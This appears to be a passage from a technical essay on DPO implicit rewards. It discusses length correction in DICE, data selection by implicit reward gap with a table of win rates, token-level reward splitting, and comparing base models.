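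DICE needs only the correct order of the best and worst responses, but it must correct for length bias. Without a correction, the chosen responses were on average 1,031 characters longer than the rejected ones. When Chen, Liu and colleagues trained the weaker model for one round on self-scored pairs alone, the win rate reached 13.3% without the correction and 18.9% with it. The correction subtracts 0.023 per character from the implicit reward, or about 23 units for 1,000 characters. As a utility difference, 23 units would mean odds of about 10 billion to 1, which is hard to believe. Either these implicit rewards are far from any utility difference in size, or the calculation omitted β. Neither would affect the method much, since it uses only the ranking.

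In the DICE experiments, the implicit reward also agreed with GPT-4o on 69.8% of 500 pairs of the policy's own responses, compared with 62.4% for an explicit reward model trained on the same data. This seems to contradict the comparisons in which explicit models did better, but the pairs came from the DICE training set, which was made up of the pairs whose length-corrected implicit rewards differed most. A fairer test would draw pairs at random. The gains from DICE stopped after about three rounds, so errors in the implicit reward may eventually limit the method.

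Data selection by implicit reward gap needs a rough ranking of gap sizes across the dataset. If the implicit reward exaggerated every utility gap threefold, the method that Qi and colleagues propose would choose the same records. Its benefit also depends on the task. For training explicit reward models, the full dataset gave a higher total score than the selected tenth on three of four datasets. For DPO, the length-corrected win rates were:

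| Dataset | Selected tenth | Random tenth | Full dataset |
|---|---|---|---|
| SHP | 17.9% | 16.6% | 17.8% |
| Skywork | 20.6% | 19.6% | 18.1% |
| UltraFeedback | 18.4% | 17.5% | 18.4% |
| RLHFlow | 19.9% | 18.6% | 18.7% |

On Skywork, training on a random tenth of the data did better than training on the full dataset, so part of the improvement there came from using less data. Selecting by the gap did about 1 percentage point better than random selection on each dataset. This suggests that the gap contains some useful information, but not that it measures a difference in utility.

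Splitting the implicit reward among tokens is more demanding. *Unleashing Implicit Rewards* (2026) describes models that learn from labels marking only whether a complete answer is correct, and then use each token's log-ratio as feedback on individual steps. Reinforcement learning adds these values up, so their relative sizes matter as well as their order. Correct totals for a few complete answers don't determine the token values, because a two-token answer with an implicit reward of 1 could get all of it from either token. Determining the split also requires correct implicit rewards for other answers that begin with the same token.

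Comparing two base models, which have had no preference training, requires the weakest assumptions. The log-ratio shows which texts one model assigns a higher probability than the other does. This can be a useful description of how the models differ, and it is valid whether or not the difference reflects any utility.
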